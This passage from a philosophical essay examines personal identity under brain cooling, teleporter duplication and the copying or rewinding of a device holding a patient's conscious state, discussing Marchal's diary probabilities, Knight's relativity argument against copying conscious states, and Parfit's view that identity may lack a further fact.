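The conclusion implies that the surgical patients whose brain activity stopped when they were cooled died on the operating table, and that a different person woke up in each case. Solé accepts this, writing that after such surgery "you (meaning your self) would never truly wake up", and interviewing the patients could not prove him wrong.

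Solé is less clear about what ends the subject's existence. In some places he says it is a stop in brain activity, and in others a break in the stream of consciousness. If a break in the stream is enough, dreamless sleep is as deadly as the surgery, and patients who don't fear sleep have no special reason to fear the operation. If only a stop in activity is fatal, Solé needs to explain how the activity of an unconscious brain keeps a subject in existence.

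Bodily and psychological theories both imply that the revived patient is the same person, since the brain is the same and the memories have survived in it. This agreement is some evidence that the person is the same, although philosophers design their theories partly to fit such judgments. The capacity view has more trouble, because a very cold brain cannot produce consciousness and would die if left to itself. Defenders of the view must therefore count a capacity for consciousness that only outside help can restore.

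Labukt (2023), in *Some Problems for the Phenomenal Approach to Personal Identity*, considers a series of increasingly destructive botched tonsil operations. In the mildest, a drug briefly disables the tissue that produces consciousness, and the brain repairs itself. In the most extreme, the surgeon dissolves that tissue in acid, and a machine rebuilds it exactly from the same particles. Labukt struggles to see how even this would be bad for the patient. Someone who agrees has no reason to think that halting the device would end the patient's existence. The example is less relevant to loading the file on a second machine, because that machine is made of different matter.

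### Marchal's traveler in two cities

The third step of Marchal's argument turns his teleporter into a duplicator. A machine in Brussels scans and destroys the traveler, and machines in Washington and Moscow each rebuild the traveler from the scan. If comp is true, the traveler survives.

An outside observer can be certain that one traveler will appear in each city. But suppose we ask the traveler beforehand what they will write in their own diary. Neither later diary will contain "I feel myself to be in both Washington and Moscow." The traveler in Washington can learn about the other only from evidence such as a phone call. Because the two cities play interchangeable roles, Marchal gives each a chance of one half, though he says he chooses a definite number partly to simplify the presentation.

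He suggests that repeating the experiment would support this figure. Suppose every traveler returns to Brussels and goes through the machine again, ten times in all. There will then be 2^10 = 1,024 diaries, and the number that record exactly *k* arrivals in Washington is

10! / (*k*! (10 − *k*)!).

This gives 252 diaries with five arrivals in Washington, and 672, about two thirds of the total, with between four and six. Only one records Washington every time. Most diaries look like records of fair coin tosses, so if every diary counts equally, they support a one-half chance of arriving in Washington each time.

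It is less clear which outcome the chance applies to. If branching kills the traveler, they have no chance of waking in either city. If two travelers shared a body in Brussels all along, each can sensibly wonder which city they are going to. On Parfit's view, someone who knows that each city will have one traveler, both fully connected to the present one, may already know everything there is to know about the outcome.

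In the fourth step, the machine in Moscow waits before rebuilding its traveler. Marchal argues that the delay doesn't change the traveler's chances of ending up in each city, because the traveler cannot notice it. One could object that the traveler in Washington is at first the only copy, and is therefore the only one who continues the original person. The traveler who later wakes in Moscow will write the same diary entry whether or not this is true, so the entry cannot be used to settle the objection.

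In the fifth step, nobody destroys the original. The machine in Brussels scans the traveler and sends the description to Amsterdam, where another machine builds a copy. Marchal treats staying in Brussels as a reconstruction with no delay, so the traveler again has a one-half chance of ending up in each city. He admits that this is counterintuitive, since the machine in Brussels only takes a very precise picture. If the traveler felt certain of staying in Brussels, the traveler in Amsterdam will discover that this was a mistake but will never convince the one in Brussels.

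Every backup of the patient's device is a picture of this kind. If the hospital will one day load it, the patient should, by Marchal's reasoning, give a chance of one half to finding that the next moment is the day of the loading. If the hospital will load *n* copies and each counts equally, the patient's chance of staying put is

1 / (*n* + 1),

or one percent for 99 copies. A patient who thinks that identity follows the hardware can ignore these numbers and expect to stay in the original machine.

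### Knight's case against copying

Andrew Knight, the director of an organization called Brain-in-a-Vat Research, takes such puzzles as evidence that nobody can copy a conscious state at all. Knight (2025), in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, argues that three assumptions cannot all be true:

- *Supervenience.* Some physical state is enough to produce a given conscious state of a person.
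- *Identity.* As that physical state develops, the conscious states it goes on to produce belong to the same person.
- *Copiability.* Someone can reproduce the physical state elsewhere without stopping other copies from developing.

Suppose engineers copy Alice's state to two places so far apart that no signal can pass between them during the experiment. The copies open their eyes and see different views. Knight says that Alice must experience neither view, both or just one. She can't experience neither, because each copy would have been enough by itself and the other is too far away to interfere. She can't experience both, because no experience can depend on two places that no signal connects. And nothing could select just one. The order of the copies couldn't, for instance, because special relativity implies that observers moving differently will disagree about which came first. Knight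 thinks Identity is very well supported, so he rejects Copiability. Because software can always be copied, he concludes that no program could produce Alice's conscious states.

Knight (2019), in *Refuting Strong AI*, had already applied similar reasoning to resetting a computer. In the patient's case, Monday's state leads to Tuesday's experiences and then, after the rewind, to Wednesday's. Knight argues that since both streams start from the same conscious state, the subject would have to experience them simultaneously, which is impossible. If the subject experienced only the later stream, whether anyone experienced Tuesday would depend on what the technicians did afterward.

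Both arguments depend on the premise that the same physical state must produce the same *subject*, and not just the same kind of experience. Knight defends this premise by arguing that any difference between two subjects would have to come from a physical difference, and that there is none. But the copies do differ physically, because they are in different places and have different histories. Two identical kettles can boil in exactly the same way, but there are still two boilings, and if one kettle then runs dry, nobody asks which kettle "the" boiling followed. Likewise, if the two copies of Alice are two people who begin with matching experiences, there is no contradiction in each seeing a different view.

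Knight anticipates the reply that the copy is someone else. In that case, he says, nobody has copied *my* conscious state, and uploading me is still impossible. The hardware view also implies this, and on that view the copy is fully conscious. In 2019 Knight concluded that no computer will ever be conscious, but in 2025 he allows that a consciousness that can be copied might exist if it lacked identity over time.

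Even someone who accepts the premise can avoid the contradiction. Alice might have one experience in one place and another elsewhere, with no experience that combines them, and relativity rules out only a combined experience. Similarly, a rewound patient might live through Tuesday, lose all trace of it and then live through Wednesday. Knight considers this reply and objects that there is no more reason to say Tuesday came after Monday than to say Wednesday did, but this is a problem only if exactly one of them can have come after Monday.

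He also dismisses the usual thought experiments about branching as circular, because they assume that copying is possible. But he assumes this himself to derive his contradiction, so critics are entitled to use the same assumption to show that the contradiction does not follow. Copying the state of a digital device is routine anyway, and the only doubt is whether the copies are conscious.

Knight's premise unexpectedly favors a patient who is paused only once. In the 2019 paper, he imagines that someone takes your brain apart and reassembles it in the same state, perhaps a million years later, thousands of light-years away and from different matter. He thinks you would experience one continuous stream that skipped the interval. On this premise, loading the file elsewhere is as safe as halting the clock. The difficulty for Knight is that technicians could also load the file twice.

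### Why the one who wakes cannot tell

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that scans a person in one box and builds a perfect duplicate in another. After a moment of unconsciousness, both wake in boxes that look the same, with the same apparent memories, and each believes they are the one who stepped in. One of them is wrong, but neither can find out which by thinking about it.

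The patient is in the same position after any of the four procedures. The saved state contains the memory of beginning the sentence, so whoever wakes will say "It's still me" even if the original subject is gone. By Bayes's theorem, as with reports of consciousness, this statement doesn't change the probability that the same subject has resumed. In one respect this problem is worse than the earlier one, because a conscious patient could at least know that they were conscious. Here we have already granted that the one who wakes is conscious, sincere and sane, but they still can't know whether they are the original subject, because a successor who came into existence that morning would have the same feeling of having been there all along.

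This also weakens Knight's case for Identity. He argues that when you decide to eat an apple and then taste it without surprise, you confirm that you are still the same person. But a successor who had inherited your expectation would not be surprised either. He adds that science would be impossible if the scientist who planned an experiment could not expect to be the one who read the results. Yet scientists often take over experiments from colleagues, and to do so they need a reliable record.

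The technicians' log would show which machine ran, what they loaded and how many copies they made. This may settle who woke up for someone who already accepts a theory of identity, but it cannot show which theory is correct. Similarly, matching fingerprints can help a court identify a person, but they are not what makes someone the same person. Parfit's article begins with cases of this kind, in which we know the answer to every question except the one about identity. Parfit thinks there need not be a further fact that we have failed to discover, though it is natural to assume there is one. If there is none, a patient who knew what would happen to every circuit and memory would have nothing left to find out.
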